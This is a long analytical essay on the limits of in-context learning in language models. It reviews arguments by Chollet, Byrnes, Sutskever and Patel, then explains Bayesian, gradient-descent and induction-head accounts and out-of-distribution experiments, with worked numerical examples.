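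Chollet has had to allow exceptions. In December 2024 he credited OpenAI's o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). ARC Prize, which he co-founded, later released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and critics complained that the scoring was unfair to models. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, he replied that models do well only when people build elaborate software around them, and that the intelligence is then in the software.

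By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet reviewed before publication, admits that the organisation had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines. ARC Prize accepts that Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment and pursue goals in it without instructions. But it doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, while the real world is open-ended.

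This is strong evidence against the claim that models are helpless before anything new. Chollet's point about software is also harder to argue here. The software Astra used for this result preserved the model's own reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, which is general help rather than hints about the games, although Astra did score much lower with a simpler setup. The result does not invalidate the measure itself. Taking few actions means having little experience of the games, but nobody knows how much prior knowledge Astra brought to them.

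Chollet and Sutton would interpret further successes of this kind differently. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A model with frozen weights could in principle meet that definition through its context alone, which would be a success by Chollet's standard but would count against Sutton's theory.

### Eighteen simulated years and thirty hours of driving

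A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours also brings a lifetime of other experience to the first lesson. For this reason, Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agreed in a LessWrong discussion that it is unfair to compare the teenager with self-driving systems, which train on enormous amounts of driving data. Critics of current AI often use this comparison to argue that machines learn very inefficiently, but Byrnes doesn't rely on it.

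Byrnes's own argument gives the machine that lifetime as well. He imagines a known general-purpose learning algorithm that spends the equivalent of 18 years roaming virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He says that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one existed, he argues, somebody would surely have used it, because the method would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He concludes that the brain can do something no existing algorithm can, even with the same data.

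This argument is better than the familiar one because pointing to the teenager's prior doesn't answer it. Its weak step is to infer that nobody could do this from the fact that nobody has. A company might have the right algorithm but lack the computing power to run 18 years of rich experience through a very large network, or be unable to fit that network into a car.

Byrnes's opponent, who wrote the post that started the discussion, held roughly this view. The opponent gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a reinforcement-learning system that plans with a learned model of its environment, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. This version would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computers now in Tesla's cars. Two years is much less experience than a teenager's 18, but all of it would be driving. Byrnes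 asked for a learner that gets most of its experience elsewhere and needs only 30 hours of driving, and his opponent conceded that some algorithmic ideas for that are still missing.

The critics also disagree about what current algorithms are missing. One popular explanation is size: if the brain is like a language model with 100 trillion parameters, that alone might let it learn from less data. Byrnes finds this explanation coherent but thinks it is wrong. He points out that brains keep learning throughout life and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. He also thinks brains have nothing like a model's direct training to imitate. He guesses that the right algorithm could reach human level on a single gaming graphics card. Yarrow Bouchard also thinks current algorithms lack something fundamental, but concludes that human-level AI is not close at all,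 because nobody knows how to supply what is missing.

Another of Byrnes's observations counts against the idea that people learn well because they receive so much sensory data. He says that nearly all of this data is visual, yet people born blind are about as clever and competent as everyone else, except where sight is directly relevant. The same goes for deafblind people. If people can lack most of this data and still be about as competent, then either the missing data is redundant or they are very good at learning from what remains.

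Byrnes's thought experiment is also a clear test of his claim. The claim would be false if a machine using a known algorithm passed an ordinary driving test after its 30 hours, without having trained on recorded driving. Such training would let it learn to drive during the 18 years instead of the 30 hours.

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, makes a broader claim that doesn't depend on any theory of the brain. He told Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can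 find and then generate more. That would explain why a model can excel at a programming test and still make odd mistakes in everyday work.

Sutskever also addresses the comparison with evolution. He argues that evolution may well have given people a strong prior for seeing and walking, which their ancestors did for millions of years, but it can't have prepared them specifically for mathematics or programming, which people also learn quickly and reliably. He takes this as a sign that people simply have a better way of learning. The best reply is that mathematics and programming use much older abilities, such as language, planning and a sense of space, so a strong prior could still explain much of the speed.

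Sutskever's two-students comparison is an analogy, but researchers could test it. They could train a model and people on the same kind of task, then compare how much each improves at related tasks that neither had practised. Sutskever would be wrong if the models improved as much as the people did. The other side replies with Amodei's forecast that broader reinforcement learning will generalise more widely.

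### Workers who improve on the job

Patel's version of the criticism doesn't depend on claims about brains or the size of the world. In his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it.

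Patel thinks this answer misses the reason people are worth employing. The biologist's laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, so a model trained to read them would be of little use to the next laboratory. She has many other small tasks that are just as specific to her laboratory, and nobody could afford to build a training procedure for each. A human assistant does not need one, because a colleague can explain what to look for and the assistant gets better with practice. In the break-even formula, each such task has only one customer, who would have to bear the whole cost of training.

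Patel also sees evidence in AI companies' spending. They pay suppliers to build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who likens this training to the expert systems of an earlier era, except that specialists now supply worked examples instead of rules.

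The dilemma is too simple, because even a model that learned very well on the job would be cheaper to run if it already knew how to use a browser. Patel concedes this for common tools. His point about local skills is stronger, because no AI company can prepare a model for facts and habits that exist in only one office.

Patel expects that AI will take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do, and that this ability will improve gradually, as in-context learning did after GPT-3. He would have to change his mind sooner if a model could join the biologist's laboratory, receive the same slides and spoken corrections as a new assistant, and do the job as well as the assistant after a month, without an engineer building a training procedure for it.

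A reader's comment under the essay makes two good replies. One is that all the copies of a model should be considered as a single learner. Suppose a model needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn a job. If ten thousand copies do the job and pool what they learn, they get that experience in a tenth of the time a person would take. The commenter acknowledges that this fails for skills such as winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. It also fails for the biologist if her laboratory has only a few hundred slides, because ten thousand copies can't learn from those any faster than one can.

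The commenter's other suggestion, which fits her case better, is that training in enough varied environments might give models a general ability to work out what is going on in an unfamiliar situation and keep notes. In-context learning would then become a form of continual learning. The model would need no more slides than a human assistant does, if it could learn from the few in its context.

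## How a model with fixed weights learns from its context

How much a model could learn from a few slides depends on what its network does with them in its context. Researchers have three main accounts of this, all incomplete. Some think the examples help the model recognize which task from its training it is facing. Others think the network runs a learning algorithm on the examples as it processes them. A third group examines the internals of networks to find the components responsible for the learning. The accounts overlap, but they imply different limits on what a model can learn from its context.

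### How attention works

A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. A feedforward network changes each vector separately, and attention moves information from one vector to another. Earlier text can affect how the model processes later text only through attention.

For each token, attention uses fixed weights to compute three further vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The query roughly encodes what information would help at this position, the key encodes what kind of information the token carries, and the value is the information itself. The layer compares the current token's query with the key of each token in the context by taking their dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results). A function called softmax then turns these scores into shares that add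 up to one, and the layer adds up the values in those proportions:

output = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *v*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ).

If two tokens have attention scores of 1.1 and 0, their shares of the attention are about 75% and 25%. Training fixes the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, but the shares depend on the text. The same network therefore combines its inputs differently for every prompt, which allows it to learn from the prompt without any change to its weights.

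### Inference over tasks met in training

The sentences of a document are usually related. A page of short biographies may repeatedly go from name to nationality to occupation, and a network predicts such a page better once it has inferred what kind of page it is. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that a prompt full of examples triggers the same inference. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", because the examples indicate a pattern it learned during pretraining.

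If *t* stands for a task, the model's prediction is an average over all the tasks it knows, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

*p*(answer | prompt) = Σₜ *p*(answer | *t*, prompt) × *p*(*t* | prompt).

The last factor, the posterior, comes from Bayes' theorem. Suppose a model knows only two ways to continue a name, by nationality or by occupation, and the prior odds are 99 to 1 against nationality. Suppose also that each example is ten times as probable if the task is nationality as it is if the task is occupation, and that the model would answer "Polish" with probability 0.9 if the task is nationality and never if it is occupation.

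| Examples | Odds for nationality | Probability of nationality | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 10 : 99 | 9% | 8% |
| 2 | 100 : 99 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 1,000 : 99 | 91% | 82% |
| 4 | 10,000 : 99 | 99% | 89% |

Four examples are enough to overcome a prior of 1%. Rarer tasks don't need many more, since each further factor of ten in the prior odds requires only one more example. At prior odds of one to a million, the model would reach even odds after six. This is very efficient learning, but the examples only affect which parts of its existing knowledge the model uses, and add nothing to what it knows about Marie Curie or nationalities.

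If a task has a prior probability of zero, no number of examples can raise it, since zero times any number is still zero. The examples only increase the probability of whichever familiar task comes closest to fitting them. GPT-3's failure with reversed words looks a little like this, although reading tokens instead of letters also made the task harder for the model.

The main difficulty for Xie and colleagues was that prompts differ from ordinary documents. A prompt might jump from "German" at the end of one example to "Mahatma Gandhi" at the start of the next, which a real biography would hardly do. They proved that the model's answers still approach the best possible as the number of examples grows, provided that each example carries more information about the task than these jumps obscure. The proof assumes that the task is one of those that generated the training data.

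Xie and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters using artificial data, so they knew exactly what the training text contained. They generated about ten million tokens of it from five hidden patterns. Transformers trained on this text learned from examples in their prompts, and so did an older type of recurrent network. Both became more accurate with longer and more numerous examples. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new patterns. It also failed after training on a single pattern, presumably because training then didn't require the network to identify which pattern a text came from. However, training on only five patterns gives a network little pressure to develop anything more general than recognition.

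Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, extended the theory to tasks that come in types. "Fit a straight line" is a type, and each particular line is a task within it. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = gap between the model and the ideal Bayesian predictor + uncertainty of the ideal predictor.

More pretraining can close the gap, but it does nothing about the uncertainty, which only more examples in the context can reduce. Some of that uncertainty is about which type of task the model faces. Wakayama and Suzuki proved an upper limit on the error this causes, and its main term is proportional to

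((1 − α) / α) × exp(−*Dk* / 2).

Here α is the prior probability of the right type, *k* is the number of examples, and *D* measures how strongly an average example favours the right type over its closest rival. With α = 0.01, the fraction is 99, the same odds as in the table. The exponential soon makes the whole term negligible as *k* grows. As α approaches zero, the fraction grows without limit.

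Once the model has identified the type of task, such as fitting a line, it still has to work out which line, and this takes about as many examples as any good statistical method would need. Wakayama and Suzuki conclude that tests with few examples mainly measure how well a model distinguishes types of task, and that only tests with more examples measure learning within a type. If they are right, a good score after five examples is weak evidence that a model can learn something new. They confirmed the pattern in a small transformer trained on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression problems. Its error stayed close to the ideal predictor's, and within a few examples it approached the error of a predictor that was given the type in advance.

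Some of the evidence from real language models comes from prompts with wrong answers. Min and colleagues, whose experiments the Stanford AI Lab describes on its blog, tested twelve models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. When they replaced the answers in the examples with random ones from the same set of options, accuracy barely fell and stayed well above its level without examples. But when they replaced the example questions with unrelated news sentences, or the answers with unrelated English words, accuracy fell by up to 16 percentage points.

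The kind of text and the set of possible answers in a prompt's examples help a model identify the task. They can show that the task is to judge whether a review is positive or negative, even when the answers given in the examples are wrong.

The Stanford post also describes a case that doesn't fit so well. GPT-3 learned to label items almost perfectly by a deliberately unnatural scheme, in which sports counted as animals and vegetables as sports. The correct answers in the examples did matter in this case. The post suggests that the model may have combined pieces it knew, such as the ordinary categories and swapping labels. The combination would then have a prior above zero even though it never occurred in training.

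That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory much harder to test. If the prior covers whatever a model can assemble from familiar parts, we can no longer tell which tasks have a prior of zero by listing the tasks in the training data. A defender can attribute any success on a new task to a new combination of familiar parts.

### A learning algorithm inside the forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to prediction. For the simplest kind of regression, it performs the same calculation as a learning algorithm, even though learning algorithms usually adjust weights and a forward pass leaves them fixed.

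Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), and the task is to predict *y* for a new *x*. A statistician might fit a line *y* = *wx* by making the squared error as small as possible:

*L*(*w*) = ½ Σᵢ (*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks, starts with some value of *w* and moves it a little in the direction that reduces *L*. The slope of *L* is Σᵢ (*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ, which at *w* = 0 equals −Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ. One step of size η from zero therefore gives

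*w* = η Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ,

and the prediction for the new *x* is

*wx* = Σᵢ (*x* × *x*ᵢ) × (η*y*ᵢ).

Attention without the softmax is called linear attention, and its output is Σᵢ (*q*·*k*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ. If the query is *x*, the keys are the *x*ᵢ and the values are the η*y*ᵢ, this output equals the expression above. If each *x* is a vector instead of a single number, the products become dot products and the rest of the argument stays the same.

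With the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a step size of 0.2, gradient descent gives *w* = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2 and predicts 2 × 3 = 6. Linear attention makes the same prediction without calculating *w*. It scores the two points 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, multiplies these scores by the values 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and adds the products to get 1.2 + 4.8 = 6.

The answer is exactly right, since both points lie on *y* = 2*x*, but only because the step size happens to suit them. With the points (1, 2) and (3, 6), on the same line, the same layer gets *w* = 0.2 × 20 = 4 and predicts 12. More steps of that size would not help, because *w* would alternate between 0 and 4. The step size is part of the fixed weights, so it has to be set during training to suit the kind of data the model is expected to see, which makes it a prior too, though a less obvious one than a list of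 tasks.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave this construction and then checked whether training would find it. They trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems with ten examples each. Apart from a difference in scale, the trained weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. When they tested the layer on numbers from a wider range than in training, its error grew just as that of gradient descent did with a step size tuned to the old range.

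Networks with two or five layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps and matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps. The match was worse with softmax, which real language models use. Von Oswald and colleagues also showed that placing a feedforward network before the attention lets the model fit curves, because the attention then performs its regression on features the feedforward network computes. In this version of the account, a model can learn a new task in context only if some weighted sum of features it already computes comes close to solving the task.

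Gradient descent does not fully describe how larger networks learn from context. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained softmax-attention transformers of various depths on linear regression problems with eight input variables. One-layer networks behaved most like a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not very close. Networks with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, which pulls its estimates towards zero, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, which finds the exact best fit.

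They also added noise to the data. The best estimate then depends on how large the noise is compared with the spread of slopes in the training problems. For a single input,

*w* = Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / (Σᵢ *x*ᵢ² + σ²/τ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² the variance of the slopes. For the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), this gives 10/5 = 2 without noise and a prediction of 6 for the query. If the two variances are equal, it gives 10/6 and a prediction of 5, because part of the apparent slope may be due to noise. The trained transformers followed this rule at every noise level Akyürek and colleagues tried.

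Ridge regression computes the prediction that is best according to Bayes' theorem, so the first two accounts are compatible for this problem. Akyürek and colleagues also found traces of the computation inside the transformer. They trained a small separate network to read the estimated slopes from the transformer's internal activity, and it succeeded in the later layers but not in the input layer.

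In this construction, running more steps of an algorithm takes proportionally more layers, so a network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can run in a single pass. A language model can partly get around this limit by writing out intermediate results and reading them back.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a much more general result about weights and context. They showed that adding context has the same effect on a transformer layer's output as changing the weights of the feedforward network that follows the attention. Let *W* be the first of those weights, *a* the output of attention without the context, and *a* + δ its output with the context. The smallest change to *W* that has the same effect is

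Δ*W* = (*W*δ)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖².

With single numbers in place of vectors, suppose *W* = 3 and the context raises the output of attention from 2 to 5. The network then computes 3 × 5 = 15. Without the context, a weight of 7.5 would give the same result, since 7.5 × 2 = 15. The formula gives the difference between the two weights, 4.5.

The result shows only a limited resemblance between in-context learning and fine-tuning. As Dherin and colleagues explain, the model never computes the new weights. The equivalence holds for any prompt, including gibberish, and even for an untrained network, so it can't be evidence that the network learns something useful. Dherin and colleagues also write the successive weight changes as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that simple algebra allows this for any series of additions. Because the change depends on the token the network is processing, the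 formula doesn't give a single set of new weights that a developer could save.

Regression problems with independent examples also leave out something important about text, in which neighbouring items tend to resemble one another. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out what this does to linear attention. If ℓ examples are weakly correlated with one another but not with the query, they are worth only

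ℓ × (1 + ρ) / (*k* + ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the variance of the noise and *k* is 1 for independent examples and larger for correlated ones. Without noise and with *k* = 4, forty examples teach as much as ten. A laboratory that gave a model forty slides from the same patient could expect a loss of this kind.

The effect reverses when the query resembles the examples too, because the network can then use the resemblance. Letey and colleagues found that softmax attention gains much more from this than linear attention does. The derivation above therefore leaves out one of the strengths of attention in real language models. It also relies on small networks trained for regression, and none of the experiments by von Oswald, Akyürek or Letey and their colleagues used a model trained on text.

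### Induction heads and task recognition

Research on circuits starts from the network's components, such as attention heads. A layer usually has several heads, which compute attention in parallel, each with its own weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines a kind of head that continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Olga Petrova" and later "Olga" again, the head makes "Petrova" more probable as the next word.

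When "Olga" appears again in a text that has mentioned "Olga Petrova", a model can predict "Petrova" using two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information from each token to the next, so the vector for "Petrova" also records that "Olga" came before it. At the second "Olga", the later head, called the induction head, forms a query that matches this record, retrieves the information about "Petrova" and raises its probability. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it doesn't depend on the pair having appeared in training.

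Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers at many points in training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared suddenly and early, at the same time as a sharp improvement in in-context learning. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed earlier or later, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. When they disabled the heads during use in small models with only attention layers, most of the in-context learning disappeared. They propose that the same heads also match the current passage to earlier ones that are only similar to it, and that this accounts for most in-context learning in large models.

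"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes its evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models but mainly correlational for large ones. It measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A model's predictions can improve a good deal just because it remembers names and phrases from earlier in the text, so induction heads could explain most of this improvement and still explain little of how GPT-3 learned to unscramble words.

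Copying from the most similar example doesn't explain everything models do. That strategy fails Yang and colleagues' test with invented word endings, which OLMo-2-7B eventually passed. Some mechanism in the model must combine pieces from different examples, which a single induction head doesn't do.

A more recent study, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026), found induction heads alongside a quite different mechanism in two-layer transformers trained to predict the next state in sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between a fixed set of states, here ten, and a table gives the probability of each next state based only on the current one. Every training sequence came from one of a limited number of such tables.

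There are two good ways to do this. One is to count how often each state has followed the current one. If state A has occurred three times in the sequence so far, followed twice by B and once by C, a reasonable estimate of the probability that B follows the next A is 2/3. This works for any chain, but accurate estimates need a long sequence. The other way is to recognise which of the training chains produced the sequence and use its table of probabilities. If the table gives B a probability of 0.9 after A, the network can use that figure as soon as it has identified the chain. This needs a shorter sequence but gives poor predictions for a chain that wasn't in the training data.

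Gibson and colleagues found both methods in their networks and traced each by cutting connections one at a time to see which ones mattered. An induction head did the counting. Recognition used what they call a task recognition head, which encodes each pair of neighbouring states, averages the results over the whole sequence into one vector, and uses that vector to retrieve the right probabilities from the network's weights. When the researchers inserted the vector from one chain's sequence while the network was processing another chain's sequence, the network made its predictions from the first chain's table. The method a network ended up with depended on how many chains it had trained on and for how long.

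Further tests suggested that the averaged vector holds the posterior over the training chains, which is the probability of each chain given the sequence. So part of this small network comes close to carrying out the Bayesian calculation in the table above. Another circuit in the same kind of network handles sequences on which that calculation would fail because it considers only the training chains.

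Chollet claims that in-context learning consists of fetching memorised programs. The task recognition head does more or less this, but the induction head doesn't, because it estimates probabilities that were never in the training data. Its way of learning is still narrow and fixed by the weights, since it counts what followed what. Gibson and colleagues found that the recognition circuit can learn to handle new chains if its vector is large enough and the training varied enough, so the division between the two isn't strict.

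Their networks were tiny. Large language models also contain induction heads, and other researchers have found vectors in these models that seem to represent the current task. But according to Gibson and colleagues, nobody had yet identified a circuit in these models that recognises the task.

### Where the accounts conflict

An ideal learner that knows its examples are independent should ignore their order. The single gradient step derived above should also be unaffected by order, because it sums over the examples. Yet when Xie and colleagues gave a small transformer the same four examples in all 24 possible orders, its accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points, depending on the set of examples. GPT-3 is also sensitive to order. The awkward joins between examples may explain the effect in Xie and colleagues' artificial data, but neither account in its simple form predicts such a large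 effect.

A Bayesian learner expects new data to leave its predictions unchanged on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and it provides a more formal test of whether a learner is Bayesian. Suppose someone thinks a coin of unknown bias has a 60% chance of landing heads on the next toss. They will revise that figure up or down after the toss, but if they expect the revised figure to average 65%, they should say 65% now. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models in place of experts to supply prior knowledge, cites evidence that these models violate the property, and therefore tests task by task whether a model's use of examples is Bayesian.

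The argument about priors of zero is weaker if language models are only roughly Bayesian, because the theorem behind it applies to learners that follow Bayes' rule exactly. A model that departs from the rule might still be limited to its familiar tasks, or it might learn something a strict Bayesian with the same prior could not.

A network that fitted a rule to the examples in its prompt should do badly when the answers are random, but the models Min and colleagues tested did nearly as well with random answers as with correct ones. Those models therefore relied mostly on recognition for familiar kinds of question. GPT-3's success with the unnatural labels suggests that a model can also learn the rule from the examples when it has no familiar one to use. Both experiments used models of GPT-3's generation or earlier, and the balance between recognition and learning from the examples may well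 be different in current models.

The number of slides a model would need in the biologist's laboratory depends on which mechanism the job requires. If the model already distinguishes macrophages from their lookalikes, and the examples only have to identify the task, a handful should be enough. If it has to learn a new weighting of features it already computes, it may need many more. In Akyürek and colleagues' problems with eight inputs, fewer than eight examples were too few to determine the answer even without noise, so a model had to rely on its prior. If the laboratory's slides differ in some detail that none of the model's features capture, more slides in the context would be of little use, because recognition, regression and copying all work on features that the fixed weights supply.

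## How far in-context learning reaches beyond the training data

To a model trained only on straight lines, a curve is new in a stronger sense than a line with an unfamiliar slope. Lampinen and colleagues want researchers to test whether models can learn tasks that are new in this stronger sense, and to measure how such learning depends on the relation between the new task and the training tasks. Theory gives some reason to expect little of it. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) concluded in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, much as Xie and colleagues did, that in-context learning is more a matter of identifying a task than of learning it. But their proof, like Xie and colleagues' proof, covers only tasks that were in the training data, so experiments have to determine what happens with other tasks.

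### How many tasks a network has to see

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression with eight input variables. Each task consisted of eight slopes, and each training sequence contained up to 16 noisy examples of one task. Earlier experiments had drawn new slopes for every sequence, but this study reused a fixed list of tasks throughout training. The researchers varied the length of the list, up to about a million tasks, and kept the total number of sequences at 128 million.

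As with Gibson and colleagues' Markov chains, a network can either memorise the list and pick the entry that fits the examples, or ignore the list and fit slopes to the examples, here by ridge regression. Suppose there is only one input and the list contains the slopes 1 and 3. The prompt gives the points (1, 5) and (2, 10), which lie on a line of slope 5, so the right answer for an input of 3 is 15. The squared errors add up to 80 for slope 1 and 20 for slope 3. With a noise variance of 0.25, the value in these experiments, a network that uses only its list puts almost all the probability on slope 3 and predicts 9. Ridge regression gets a slope of 25 / (5 + 0.25) ≈ 4.8 and predicts 14.3.

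Memorising the tasks on the list gives the lowest possible training error. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks memorised them and did badly on new slopes. With longer lists, networks behaved more like ridge regression, and with the longest they matched its performance on slopes that were not in their training data.

The evidence for a threshold comes from training the networks for longer on the same list of tasks. With lists of up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the repetition encouraged memorising, as one would expect. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks or more, extra training brought the networks closer to ridge regression, and they improved on new tasks although the list had not grown. Their training error was higher than it would have been if they had memorised the list.

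The network switched from memorising to a general method at roughly 2¹⁴ training tasks for eight inputs, 2¹⁵ for sixteen and 2¹⁶ for thirty-two. This threshold grew about in proportion to the number of inputs, while the number of possible tasks grows exponentially. A network can therefore learn a general method from a small fraction of the possible tasks. A smaller network switched with only 2¹¹ to 2¹² tasks, so greater capacity seems to let a network keep memorising as the number of tasks grows, at least up to a point.

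This weakens the argument that no number of examples can raise a prior of zero. A strict Bayesian with the training list as its prior could never have answered 14.3, but the networks did. They behaved like a Bayesian whose prior covers every slope, although nothing in the training objective required this. But the unseen tasks came from the same bell-shaped distribution as the listed ones, so they were new only in the weak sense. Raventós and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how to count the tasks in ordinary text, so nobody can say how far above or below such a threshold a language model is. Below the threshold, more data without more variety made the networks worse at new tasks, and I would guess that this also applies to most other training data.

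### Tasks from a region that training left out

Leaving a whole region of tasks out of training is a harder test. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used regression tasks with ten slopes whose squares add up to one, so each task is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, and the researchers varied how far the cap extended, from 15° to the full 180°. They tested the networks on tasks from the whole sphere, with 50 examples per prompt.

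When the cap extended less than about 120°, the networks did well inside it and worse outside. With larger caps, the error was low and nearly the same everywhere, even close to the opposite pole, more than 50° from the nearest training task. With noisy answers, the change came at about 135°. Changing the number of layers or inputs made no difference.

The training region was larger than its angle suggests. In three dimensions, a 120° cap covers three quarters of the sphere. In ten dimensions, most of the surface lies near the equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of it and a 135° cap covers more than 99%. Training on a 90° cap, which is half the sphere, was not enough for the networks to learn tasks well away from any in training. They learned such tasks only once training had covered nearly all of the sphere's surface.

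Narrow training also had an advantage. With few examples in the prompt, networks trained on a small cap beat ordinary least squares on tasks from that cap, because they didn't need examples to rule out slopes outside it. Widening the training may therefore sacrifice some sample efficiency on familiar tasks.

Generalisation depended on both the number of training tasks and their spread. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks drawn from caps of different sizes. Networks trained on too few tasks memorised them and did not generalise. Networks trained on many tasks could learn any task from their cap, but they could learn all tasks only if the cap was wide.

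These results cover only changes in the slopes. The inputs came from the same distribution in training and testing, and the type of relation stayed the same. Goddard and colleagues cite other studies in which transformers failed when the input distribution changed, when the type of relation changed, or when the test tasks were orthogonal to every training task.

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, explain why a change of inputs can do so much damage. They analyse a single softmax attention layer whose inputs come from a set of *K* features, which are vectors at right angles to one another. To answer a query, the layer only has to find the examples with the same feature and copy their answer. It succeeds if the query's attention score with the right feature is well above its score with the others. If the features are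 equally common and the gap between the scores is *g*, the share of attention that goes to the right examples is

1 / (1 + (*K* − 1) × exp(−*g*)).

Suppose every feature turns by the same angle θ, each towards its own direction that training never used. In this simple case, their theorem implies the gap shrinks from *g* to *g* cos²θ. The shares for five features and an original gap of 6 are as follows.

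| Angle between old and new features | Gap | Attention on the right examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6 | 99% |
| 30° | 4.5 | 96% |
| 60° | 1.5 | 53% |
| 90° | 0 | 20% |

At 30° the layer's performance hardly drops. At 90° it spreads its attention evenly over all five features and returns the same average for every query, which is no better than guessing.

Deng and colleagues also prove that the layer can end up guessing even on a feature inside the space it trained on, if that feature points along the average of all the training features. The layer learned to tell features apart by how they differ from the average, so it has no such difference to use here. A single layer is much simpler than a language model, but induction heads also work by matching a query to similar earlier material.

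### Rules of an unfamiliar type

In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one transformer on linear functions, one on quadratic functions and one on functions computed by small neural networks, then tested each on all three types. Each transformer learned new functions of its own type almost perfectly. On the other types, its error approached that of the function of its own type that best fit the examples in the prompt.

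A network that can fit only lines through zero can be badly wrong on a curve. For example, the points (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4) follow *y* = *x*². The best slope for them is Σ*xy* / Σ*x*², and the numerator is −8 − 1 + 1 + 8 = 0. The network therefore fits a flat line and predicts 0 for an input of 3, where the right answer is 9. More points from the curve, spread evenly on both sides of zero, would give the same flat line.

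Wang and colleagues also re-examined some popular evidence that language models learn new tasks. Models can sort reviews correctly when the prompt labels them "foo" and "bar" instead of "positive" and "negative". They built an artificial version of this task, in which a network had to apply a linear rule and then look up an arbitrary label in the examples. A network trained on a wide enough variety of labels could handle labels it had never seen. The same variety did not help when the underlying rule was quadratic instead of linear. So success with "foo" and "bar" may only mean that a model can attach new names to a distinction it already makes.

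The same pattern turned up in Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024. When the examples called for an answer spelled backwards, such as a word's antonym, the model tended to reverse the original word instead, which is the more common exercise. In another test, a random rule assigned words to ten labels, and the model's accuracy stayed near 10%, which is chance. It did far better when it only had to find an earlier occurrence of the same word. I give the ten-label result less weight than Wang and colleagues do, because the rule worked on Llama's internal vectors for the words, and a person reading the words would have found no pattern either.

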